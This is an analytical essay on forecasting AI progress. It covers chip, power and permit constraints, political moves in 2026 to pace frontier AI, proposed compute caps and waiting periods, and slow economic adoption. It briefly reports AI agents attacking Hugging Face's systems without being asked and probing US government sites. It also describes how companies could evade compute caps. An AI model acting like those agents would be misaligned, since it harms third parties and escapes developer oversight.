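Governments also fund investment for reasons that a planner who cares only about consumption would ignore. The US CHIPS Act of 2022, for example, provided $39 billion in subsidies for domestic chip factories, partly because so much production was in Taiwan. Such spending raises investment even where the commercial return is poor.

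### Chips, memory and export controls

Once a company has the money, it still needs chips, and no amount of spending can make a new factory produce them right away. Epoch AI based GATE's two-year timescale on a study of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020. These factories took an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region, to go from the start of construction to production.

An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory as well as a processor. The memory supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy, and only three large companies make it. If they can supply only enough memory for a million chips, a factory that produces two million processors will have a million it can't yet sell. GATE treats computing hardware as one product, so it can't represent a shortage of one component.

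Chip supply is still growing quickly, at about 2.5-fold a year. The sixfold rate of 2023 came when Nvidia's H100 was new and ChatGPT had just created a rush for chips. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a gap between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July.

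Higher spending and better chips both contribute to this growth. If spending grows 1.7-fold a year and new capacity grows 2.5-fold, each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power as it did a year earlier. This estimate is rough because capital spending also includes buildings and power equipment.

Export controls change who gets the chips. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and it has changed the rules several times. When factories are at full capacity, the chips that Chinese companies can't buy go to other customers, so world supply hardly changes. When factories have spare capacity, the controls reduce production. They also encourage China to build its own chip industry, which could increase world supply later. GATE has a single stock of chips for the whole world, so it can't distinguish these cases. A forecast of the leading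 American developer's lead over its Chinese rivals needs to distinguish them, though a forecast for that developer alone might not.

### Power

Epoch AI estimates that a data centre Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, computing power equal to 700,000 H100s, and a capital cost of $35 billion. That comes to $32 billion per gigawatt, or $50,000 per H100 equivalent.

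A gigawatt is about what a large nuclear reactor produces. Before connecting a customer that big, a utility has to check that its lines and substations can carry the load, and often has to build new ones. Other customers and power station developers are waiting for the same engineers and equipment. AI computing as a whole already draws tens of gigawatts, which Epoch AI compares to the consumption of New York State.

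Korolov (2026), in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*, reports that shortages of power and other resources are delaying more projects than local bans are. Even the richest companies have to wait for capacity. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that in October 2026 Microsoft cut its spending plan for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late. The cut was only 3%, and the four companies Fitzgerald follows still spent a record $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

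Some developers generate their own electricity instead of waiting for a full grid connection. xAI did this at Colossus 1 in Memphis by installing gas turbines on the site. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 had the computing power of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and twice that by February 2025. Local groups objected that xAI was running the turbines without air-pollution permits. The county granted a permit for 15 of them in July 2025, about a year after the first ones arrived.

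This route has limits, because only a few manufacturers make large gas turbines and they have long waiting lists. A developer that stops waiting for a grid connection may have to wait for turbines instead. Still, a forecaster who assumed in 2024 that no data centre could grow faster than its grid connection would have been wrong about Colossus.

### Permits and local opposition

A developer also needs permission to build. Chang (2026) reports in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* that American communities passed more than 300 temporary or permanent bans on data centres between 2023 and the end of June 2026, most of them in 2026. By early October, KGTV (2026) reported a much higher count in *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*. New York State has a moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, but Aton (2026) found in *Coming to a county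 near you* that governors and legislators elsewhere were hesitant to copy it.

The number of bans is a poor measure of how much construction they prevent. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the capacity held up by the bans at 2.3 gigawatts, equivalent to about 6% of the 38 gigawatts due to start operating in 2027. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives a more worrying figure from Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks opposition. It counted 45 projects worth $68 billion that local opposition had blocked or delayed in the second quarter.

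These figures measure different things, because opponents can delay a project without a formal ban, through lawsuits, planning hearings or pressure on the company to withdraw, and many bans cover places where nobody has yet asked to build. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes local and state governments increasingly acting before developers propose specific projects. At New Carlisle's cost per gigawatt, $68 billion would pay for about 2.1 gigawatts. The 45 projects would have much more capacity than that if the developers' stated values leave out the chips, as they sometimes do.

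A refusal doesn't always end a project. In August 2025, Tucson's city council voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large data centre called Project Blue. The project lost time, but the developer kept the site, which was outside the city limits, and continued under county rules with a design that used less water.

Local opposition has probably had a small effect on total computing power so far. It could matter more if restrictions move from towns to states, or if they spread faster than developers can find other sites.

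### Why a smooth cost is a poor substitute for a permit

In GATE, a planner can always get chips faster by paying more, but a developer who is refused a planning permit can't get one by offering a higher fee.

The parts of a data centre also have to arrive together:

running capacity = the smallest of (chips delivered, buildings finished, power connected)

If a company has chips for ten gigawatts, buildings for nine and power for six, it can run only six gigawatts of chips. Spending another $10 billion on chips would add no usable compute, whereas in GATE it would always add some. Spending on a substation might add three gigawatts. Chips in storage also lose value, about 30% a year under GATE's assumption, so companies that expect delays will order fewer.

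A cost curve can give the right average while hiding the risk. If 100 one-gigawatt sites each have a 90% chance of approval and 100 councils decide independently, about 90 gigawatts will go ahead, and the total will nearly always be between 80 and 100. If one national authority makes a single decision for all the sites, the average is still 90 gigawatts, but there is a 10% chance of getting none. A cost curve adjusted to give 90 gigawatts fits the first case but leaves out the 10% risk in the second.

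A smooth curve may therefore be a reasonable approximation for hundreds of ordinary data centres under separate local rules. It works less well for the largest training runs, which depend on a few very large sites. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. That is faster than the growth in new capacity overall, so one refused permit or late substation can now delay more of a developer's plans.

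### How much a compute slowdown would matter

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in computing power would affect AI progress. It uses METR's measure of task length, the time horizon. A related METR paper had found that the horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

Their model assumes that the horizon depends on effective compute and that better algorithms come only from experiments, which also need compute. Slower growth in compute therefore slows progress in two ways, through smaller training runs and through fewer new algorithms. With steady past growth in both the horizon and compute, the result is a simple rule:

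future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

Growth rates here are logarithmic, like the orders of magnitude used earlier. If compute growth halves, the horizon takes twice as long to double.

To check one part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The relationship between compute and horizon was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as the model requires, and accounted for 91% of the variation within the families. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. Correcting for how developers had balanced model size and training data removed some of the flattening, but Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive.

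They then applied the rule to OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. Compared with the simple trend, this delayed the forecast arrival of AI that can do month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033 at 50% reliability, and by seven years at 80% reliability.

A slowdown delays longer tasks more because more of the doublings needed to reach them come after it begins. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months for three years and every 14 months after that. A task length six doublings away is reached six months late, but one ten doublings away is reached almost three years late. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper, also found that forecasts are sensitive to the doubling time. Doubling it delayed month-long tasks by 4.8 years, while halving today's horizon delayed them by only 0.6 years.

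The delays that Whitfill and colleagues project are probably too long if AI can do much of the research. Suppose labour supplies 55% of research effort and experiment compute 45%, the returns to research are 1.25, and AI keeps research labour growing at the rate compute grew before the slowdown. Halving the growth of compute would then slow the horizon's growth by about 35% instead of 50%. The METR paper also predicted that extra investment in algorithms would make up for part of any slowdown. If software alone caused a runaway acceleration, the rule would fail completely, but Whitfill and colleagues assume this won't happen.

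Vanguard's forecasts can be used to test how much this matters. If spending levelled off after 2027 and each dollar bought 1.5 times as much computing power as the year before, new capacity would grow 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, a horizon that was doubling every seven months would then double about every 16 months.

Developers could partly offset a slowdown in investment for a while by moving chips from serving customers to research. A company that raised research's share of its chips from a quarter to half would double its research compute, equivalent to about nine months of growth at the recent rate. But it would have a third fewer chips earning money at a time when investors were reluctant to provide more funding.

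## Decisions to slow down, restrict or speed up AI

Shortages of money and electricity slow AI down, but companies and governments can also slow it down or speed it up deliberately. In the autumn of 2026 they tried both. None of the four models can predict such decisions, because each one either leaves policy out or takes it as an input from the user.

### Policy as an input

Bio Anchors and Davidson's model leave policy out, so their dates are for a world in which governments never act on AI. A user could lower one of the growth rates to represent regulation, but would have to guess by how much.

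GATE has optional caps and taxes, which the user sets before running the model. A tax reduces the planner's return on AI investment, while a cap sets a limit that the planner can't exceed however much it spends. If AI in the model put half the workforce out of a job in 2031, the tax in 2032 would still be whatever the user chose at the start.

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Its online policy explorer shows how a restriction would change the forecast, but the user has to choose the restriction.

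It is sometimes right for a forecast to assume that no one will intervene. A doctor may tell a patient how a disease will progress without treatment, because the patient is deciding whether to have the treatment. A legislator deciding whether to slow AI down needs the same sort of forecast. If the forecaster had included a 30% chance of a slowdown, the forecast date would be later than the one to expect if the legislature did nothing.

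Pension funds and universities planning their courses can't control whether AI slows down, so they need an overall probability that accounts for possible slowdowns. If a forecast of 2027 assumes no slowdown, quoting it without that condition gives them a date that is too early.

Lifland and colleagues' assumption of "no substantial deliberate slowdown" also makes the forecast harder to score. If a superhuman AI researcher hasn't arrived by January 2028, people could disagree about whether the delays of 2026 were substantial. A numerical condition, such as no leading company cutting its research compute by more than half for three months, would leave less room for argument. The assumption is one-sided too, since it excludes a deliberate slowdown but allows a government crash programme.

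### Four company leaders and a president

In July 2026 it emerged that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up, although nobody had asked them to. Around the end of that month, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. Pacing AI here means deliberately delaying the date at which it reaches a given level of capability.

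On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that a more capable swarm that behaved like the one at Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed outside evaluators inside every leading company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments.

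*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within hours, three rivals had endorsed slowing down. They were Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official, replied that slowing down would let adversaries catch up, and dared Anthropic and OpenAI to do it voluntarily. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, so neither it nor its rivals should be setting the rules.

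President Trump rejected the idea the next day, telling reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Later in September, he and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers, but Trump said afterwards that the United States would not slow down.

On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

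None of this is evidence that development slowed. Anthropic's only immediate commitment on 12 September was to admit the evaluators, and Amodei wrote that pacing didn't mean halting training. METR's measurements at Anthropic ended in October, too soon to detect a change that began in mid-September. The little evidence there is suggests that development sped up. In early December, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discussed a graph from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that shows remarkable acceleration in basic training over roughly the past year.

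### The antitrust dispute

Any company may slow down by itself, but competitors that agree to slow down together risk breaking section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US law against agreements that restrain trade. In his essay, Amodei therefore suggested a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver, and the next day an OpenAI executive confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

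On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, and seeking triple damages and an injunction (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the rivals' replies as acceptance. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

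The lawsuit is poor evidence of a slowdown, because its factual sources are all public statements and press reports. Agreement that AI development should slow doesn't show that any company slowed it, and nobody has shown that any subscriber received a worse model as a result. But the case could affect timing by discouraging joint action, which would limit each company to the steps it is willing to take alone.

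The waiver also has opponents outside the courtroom, including Hanley and Rao (2026), whose *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* calls the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is understandable, since a private agreement to release products more slowly could also protect the companies' prices. A public rule for every developer would avoid that problem, because the companies would not need to agree on anything.

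### What OpenAI and Anthropic delayed

Most leading developers have set their own safety thresholds. Each names a capability, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon, and promises to have certain safeguards in place before it releases or further develops a model with that capability. A threshold delays the company only if the capability arrives before the safeguards are ready. If the capability arrives in March and the safeguards in May, for example, the company waits two months.

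Competition weakens these promises because the companies that made them can change them. OpenAI's April 2025 policy, for instance, allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI has nevertheless stopped training twice, first after the Hugging Face attack and again on 25 September, hours after it disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to resume only when confident of additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. The total length of the two halts is uncertain.

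OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra mainly affected the model's release. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the planned October launch because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model already existed by then, so it could still have helped OpenAI's staff build the next one, unless the company also barred them from using it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited about a month longer for a new model.

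In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) of Forethought estimates that failed training runs, pauses and the cancelled release together delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and suggests that a steadier pace might have avoided some of these setbacks. If so, a planned slowdown would delay a company less than it appears to, though one company's setbacks over one summer are little evidence for a general rule.

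Anthropic's delay is the clearest case of a company choosing to slow development without an incident of its own forcing it to. In late November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined principles for legislation and described what the company was already doing. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. The delay was mainly meant to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work.

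Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is substantial for Anthropic's position in the race but, based on the modelling below, may have far less effect on when dangerous AI arrives.

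### The binding rules

Laws already in force mostly require frontier developers to assess and report risks. The main European rules are in the EU's AI Act, which since August 2025 has presumed that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, test the model, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, and it can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market.

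California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and send summaries of the risks from using their models internally to the state. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar requirements but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

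These rules do little to change when AI systems gain a given capability. A developer can prepare most of the documents while training continues, and neither state limits the size of a training run. The European Commission could delay a model's release in the EU by restricting it, but customers and the researchers building its successor could already be using the model in California. The laws may have more effect on what officials know, since a regulator who learns of an incident within days can respond sooner than one who reads about it months later.

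In June, Amodei argued that Trump's executive order on AI should go further and make testing mandatory for risks including cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The November proposals would let the government block internal training and use as well as commercial releases. A law like that could directly change when AI systems gain new capabilities.

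### Pressure to go faster

Trump most often cites rivalry with China as his reason for refusing to slow down AI. Companies can also use that rivalry to argue against regulation, by telling officials that any rule on them would help China. Whether that is true depends on how large the American lead is and how much a rule would shrink it.

Military demand has so far added little to AI investment. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The combined maximum of $800 million is about 0.1% of what the largest data-centre companies are investing in 2026. The political effect could be larger, since a government that regards frontier AI as a weapon will be reluctant to let an adversary get it first.

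Tax policy is worth more to developers. Under a US law passed in July 2025, a company can deduct the whole cost of new equipment in the first year instead of spreading it over several. At the 21% corporate tax rate, a company that spends $30 billion on chips can reduce that year's tax by up to $6.3 billion. It would have saved most of this in later years anyway, but saving it early helps a company that is investing more than its cash can cover.

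Some politicians also want to stop states from regulating AI. A provision in a 2025 budget bill would have blocked state AI laws without replacing them with federal ones, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The White House and its allies in Congress have since tried again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed. Today's state laws hardly slow training, so overriding them would hardly speed it up. Blocking state laws would matter more if a state later tried to restrict training itself.

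### Alarm and fear of losing

Policy also responds to AI, and none of the models represents this response. A more capable system can cause an incident that frightens voters, who then press governments to act. Berkowitz reports that by September 2026, legislators were urging the Speaker of the House to keep Congress in session to deal with AI. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, nevertheless thought significant legislation unlikely before a major incident. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try pacing eventually, either because harmful incidents continue or because the speed of progress itself alarms them.

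The same progress can instead lead governments to cut rules and spend more. If officials believe that the next model will decide who leads the world, each advance makes falling behind look more dangerous. In September, Amodei thought companies should slow down because AI was progressing faster, while Trump opposed a slowdown because America was ahead.

A forecaster can't deal with this by multiplying in an average chance of a slowdown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fast and slow technical progress are equally likely. If nobody intervenes, a superhuman AI researcher arrives by the end of 2027 in 90% of the fast cases and 30% of the slow ones, or 60% overall. Governments intervene in 40% of the fast cases and 10% of the slow ones, and that reduces the chance of arrival to 10%. The overall probability is then

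½ × (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10%) + ½ × (0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 10%) = 43%

The average chance of intervention is 25%. A forecaster who treated that chance as unrelated to the speed of progress would get 47.5%, because they would assume slowdowns are just as likely in worlds where they make little difference. If fast progress usually led governments to race instead, the error would be in the opposite direction. Nobody has enough history to estimate either response. Moore and colleagues had at least eight years of opinion surveys for their climate model, but the political debate about pacing AI is only months old.

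### Proposals for pacing

The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then negotiate an international slowdown with China, according to Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The project calls its version of such a deal Plan A. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, has its own version, Plan S. If negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing, while also trying to slow China.

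Anthropic has also raised the possibility of an international mechanism to slow or pause AI. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that the company gave few details but mentioned treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Those treaties relied on inspectors counting missiles, but an AI agreement would need some way to check what is running on millions of chips.

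The project also proposes steps that American companies could take first. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes starting with companies reporting how they use their chips and independent auditors checking the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies then limit the share of their chips they use to make AI more capable, including for experiments, training and the AI labour that supports them. Companies could use the freed chips to serve customers or do safety research.

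Pachocki proposes that OpenAI and its rivals agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Larsen and colleagues think the agreement would help, but less than other limits. A developer could get around it by building a very capable model that never used the letter Z, which would have a very high perplexity on ordinary text. Developers could also keep improving their models through reinforcement learning after pretraining.

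The project has estimated how long some of these measures would delay AI. Its figures are medians with wide uncertainty and are for slightly different milestones.

| Measure | Projected delay |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
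| 60–90-day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months for full automation of AI research; 3.5–5 months for nearly all white-collar work |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research from January 2027 | About a year for runaway AI progress |

The delay in the first row looks surprisingly small. Researchers keep finding better algorithms during the six weeks, and the eventual training run benefits from them. The main loss is the help the new model would have given with research during that time. Lifland thinks the true delay is a little longer than the forecasting model's estimate. The forecasters also advocate slowing down, which if anything gives them a reason to emphasise how little the voluntary measures achieve.

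### What a limit does inside a model

The effect of a limit depends on which input it restricts. In the earlier base example, the gap closed in 3.7 years, or in 8.4 years if compute stopped growing. If governments froze only the size of training runs, a developer would probably use the spare chips for experiments. If that made algorithms improve fourfold a year instead of threefold, the gap would close in 6.6 years.

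If a limit on experiments halved the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency but developers kept paying for larger training runs, the same gap would take 4.8 years to close. Restricting experiments alone would therefore delay progress by only about a year in this example.

Larsen and Dean's cap covers both. In their illustrative example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research. Reducing that to 15% cuts it by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total compute grows fourfold a year, the compute available for research gets back to its old level after

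log(4.3) ÷ log(4) = 1.05 years

The result of this simple calculation is close to their estimate of a year. It also shows a weakness of limiting research's share of compute, because the limit sets research back only once and research compute then grows as fast as before. The delay is longer when chips are scarce. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, making up the same loss would take 3.6 years.

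A waiting period makes researchers work with older AI, which slows research more when AI is improving faster. Suppose AI now multiplies researchers' useful labour by 10, and the amount by which this multiplier exceeds 1, its value without AI, doubles every five months. A delay of two and a half months would leave them with a multiplier of about 7.4. Under the labour exponent of 0.55 used earlier, research would be about 15% slower. If the excess over 1 doubled every month instead, the same delay would leave them with a multiplier of 2.6 and make research 52% slower.

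The cap slows research immediately, while the waiting period has a larger effect later. For this reason, elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would like to combine the two policies. They consider the cap alone about as good as the waiting period alone, or slightly better, and would accept whichever was more politically feasible.

### Cheating, better algorithms and other countries

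A company could evade a cap by running forbidden experiments on undeclared chips or by labelling those experiments as safety research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a fuller version of their proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that basic reporting would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all a company's chips, a developer with a 15% cap could be using 21%. On the calculation above, this would shorten the one-year delay by about three months.

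A waiting period needs similar checks, because a company could secretly use the new model on unmonitored chips. Lifland argues that nearly every proposal short of switching the chips off depends on knowing what the chips are being used for.

Better algorithms weaken any limit expressed in FLOP. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer can match today's 10<sup>26</sup>-FLOP model after three years with about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. To stop the permitted capability from rising, a government would have to cut its limit by two-thirds every year. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the government would have to cut the limit a thousandfold over three years, and the rule would then cover training runs that many more organisations could afford. Limits on experiments slow the improvement in efficiency, because many better algorithms come from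 experiments.

Foreign developers limit how much one country can delay AI progress by slowing down alone. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and stop for a year, while Chinese companies continue. A Chinese company then reaches a given milestone six months after the Americans would have, so the delay is six months instead of twelve. Amodei acknowledged this in September, when he wrote that a slowdown longer than the American lead would let projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party pull ahead.

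American companies may be able to slow down more than their lead over Chinese companies suggests. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn from American models and might steal American algorithms. Parrack thinks the important advantage is chips. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this would make American research about 1.9 times as fast as Chinese research if both sides had equally capable AI, so American companies could give up part of their lead and still keep pace.

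That estimate assumes that research speed grows roughly with the square root of the number of chips, which is as uncertain as the other research equations. The estimate also depends on who shares chips with whom. If China pooled all its chips and five American companies divided theirs equally, each American company would have only 1.8 times as many as China.

### The case against slowing down

Some opponents of a pause don't want to speed AI up. Leicht considers it a blunder to stop AI and then resume from a worse position, but is more sympathetic to pacing. Leicht complains that pacing has no agreed meaning, so opponents attack measures that supporters don't want, and supporters promise benefits that no actual mechanism would provide.

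Delay also means that some people die before a cure arrives. Amodei, who expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, has written that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about what AI can do, each year of pause would mean more such deaths. He still calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

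Much of the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland is about how long safety research needs. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, and that today's models give researchers far more to study than those of 2023 did. Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. Domestic rules and a lead in chips might give the United States most of the time it needs if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is right, it needs many years and so probably needs China's agreement. So far the two governments have agreed to share information and set up a hotline for reporting incidents.

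## The delay between what AI can do and what people use it for

In GATE, the planner uses AI for a task as soon as AI can do it, provided there are enough chips and the benefit exceeds the computing cost. The model leaves out the time it takes to rewrite contracts, retrain staff and persuade regulators. The other three models leave out this delay too, but the omission matters most in GATE, which Epoch AI built mainly to study AI's effect on the economy.

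GATE's starting point makes the omission harder to notice. According to *GATE*, Epoch AI set the initial share of automated tasks at 10% so that the model's computing spending would match actual spending. The starting share therefore reflects what people use AI for, while the rest of the curve reflects what AI would be able to do.

### Growth in the model and in the world

World output has recently grown by about 3% a year. *GATE* projects growth of 6% to 60% a year while automation is under way. With the default settings at its release in March 2025, the model projected 23% growth for 2027. At that rate, the economy would double in just over three years, instead of the 23 years it takes at 3%. In 2027, the world would add about $24 trillion of output, nearly three-quarters of what the United States produces in a year.

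Potlogea and Ho call the 23% figure extremely unlikely. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance at about one in a thousand. They point out that the figure is an average for the whole world, which includes people who mine ore by hand or clean houses. The housing stock can't grow by a quarter in a year, and new medicines still have to go through clinical trials.

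Potlogea and Ho found that growth reached 12% a year once AI had automated 40% of tasks, even with workers unable to change jobs and the optional settings for research spillovers and uncertainty switched on. But none of those settings adds a delay between AI becoming able to do a task and a company using it for that task.

American figures for late 2026 don't look like the start of such a boom. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that payrolls fell by 6,000 in November. Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI since May 2023, about 0.13% of American jobs. The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. The bank also finds weaker job growth in service industries that use more AI.

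AI's clearest economic effect so far comes from building it rather than using it. US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion a year above its 2022 level, or 2.1% of GDP. That increase averages about half a percentage point of GDP a year over four years, but it added less than that to American output because many of the chips are imported.

### What the surveys count

At the end of 2025, estimates of AI use in the United States ranged from 18% to 78%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) attributes most of the difference to whom each survey counts. The table adds newer results from Lichtenberg, the polling company Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* page, and a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, described in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026).

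| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses, large and small counting equally | Any business use in the past two weeks | 25% in late 2026 |
| Gallup | US employees | Use in their own job | 53% a few times a year or more, 32% a few times a week or more, 16% daily (August 2026) |
| Real-Time Population Survey | US workers | Generative AI for work | 41% in November 2025 |
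| Survey of Business Uncertainty | US executives, with large employers counting for more | Any use by the firm | 78% in November 2025 |
| McKinsey | 1,719 people, many of them executives | Regular use in at least one business function | 89% in May–June 2026 |

Suppose nine companies with ten employees each don't use AI, and one with 910 employees does. Only 10% of the companies use AI, but 91% of the workers are at a company that does. The real economy is almost as lopsided. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but 56% of the workforce is at firms with at least 250.

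Measured adoption also depends on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. It then asked about "any of its business functions", and the figure rose to about 18%. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) found another change on 19 October 2026, when an executive order led the bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI". The latest figures may therefore not be fully comparable with those from the summer.

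If the figures are comparable, use has risen by about seven percentage points in a year. At that pace, half of American businesses would be using AI for something by mid-2030. Growth could speed up, since new technologies often spread fastest midway through their adoption. But a business counts as a user even if only one employee asked a chatbot one question in two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a paper by Census Bureau researchers, found that 57% of the businesses using AI did so in three or fewer functions, such as sales or accounting.

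Profits have changed even less than use. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, the same as a year earlier. Over that year, the share of organisations using AI that had expanded it beyond pilot projects rose from 38% to 44%. Eight in ten of the people who used AI in their own work said it made them more productive. But a worker who finishes early may spend the time saved on something the company can't sell, or on something nobody would have done otherwise. Fradkin gives the example of the podcast's transcripts, which AI now produces. Without AI, there would probably be no transcripts, so automating the task saved hardly any labour.

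### Why companies wait

The slowest part of adoption is often reorganising work. If AI cuts the time to draft an insurance letter from an hour to five minutes, but the letter then waits three days for a manager's approval, the customer hardly notices. To benefit, the insurer has to change who approves what.

McKinsey's results fit this explanation. About 6% of respondents credited AI with at least 5% of their organisation's profit and described its value as significant. Nearly three-quarters of this group said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done, compared with a quarter of other respondents. But the group was only 92 people, and McKinsey has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells advice on reorganising. Gallup's survey of employees is also consistent with the explanation. Among those whose employer had introduced AI, 65% said it had improved their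 productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation works.

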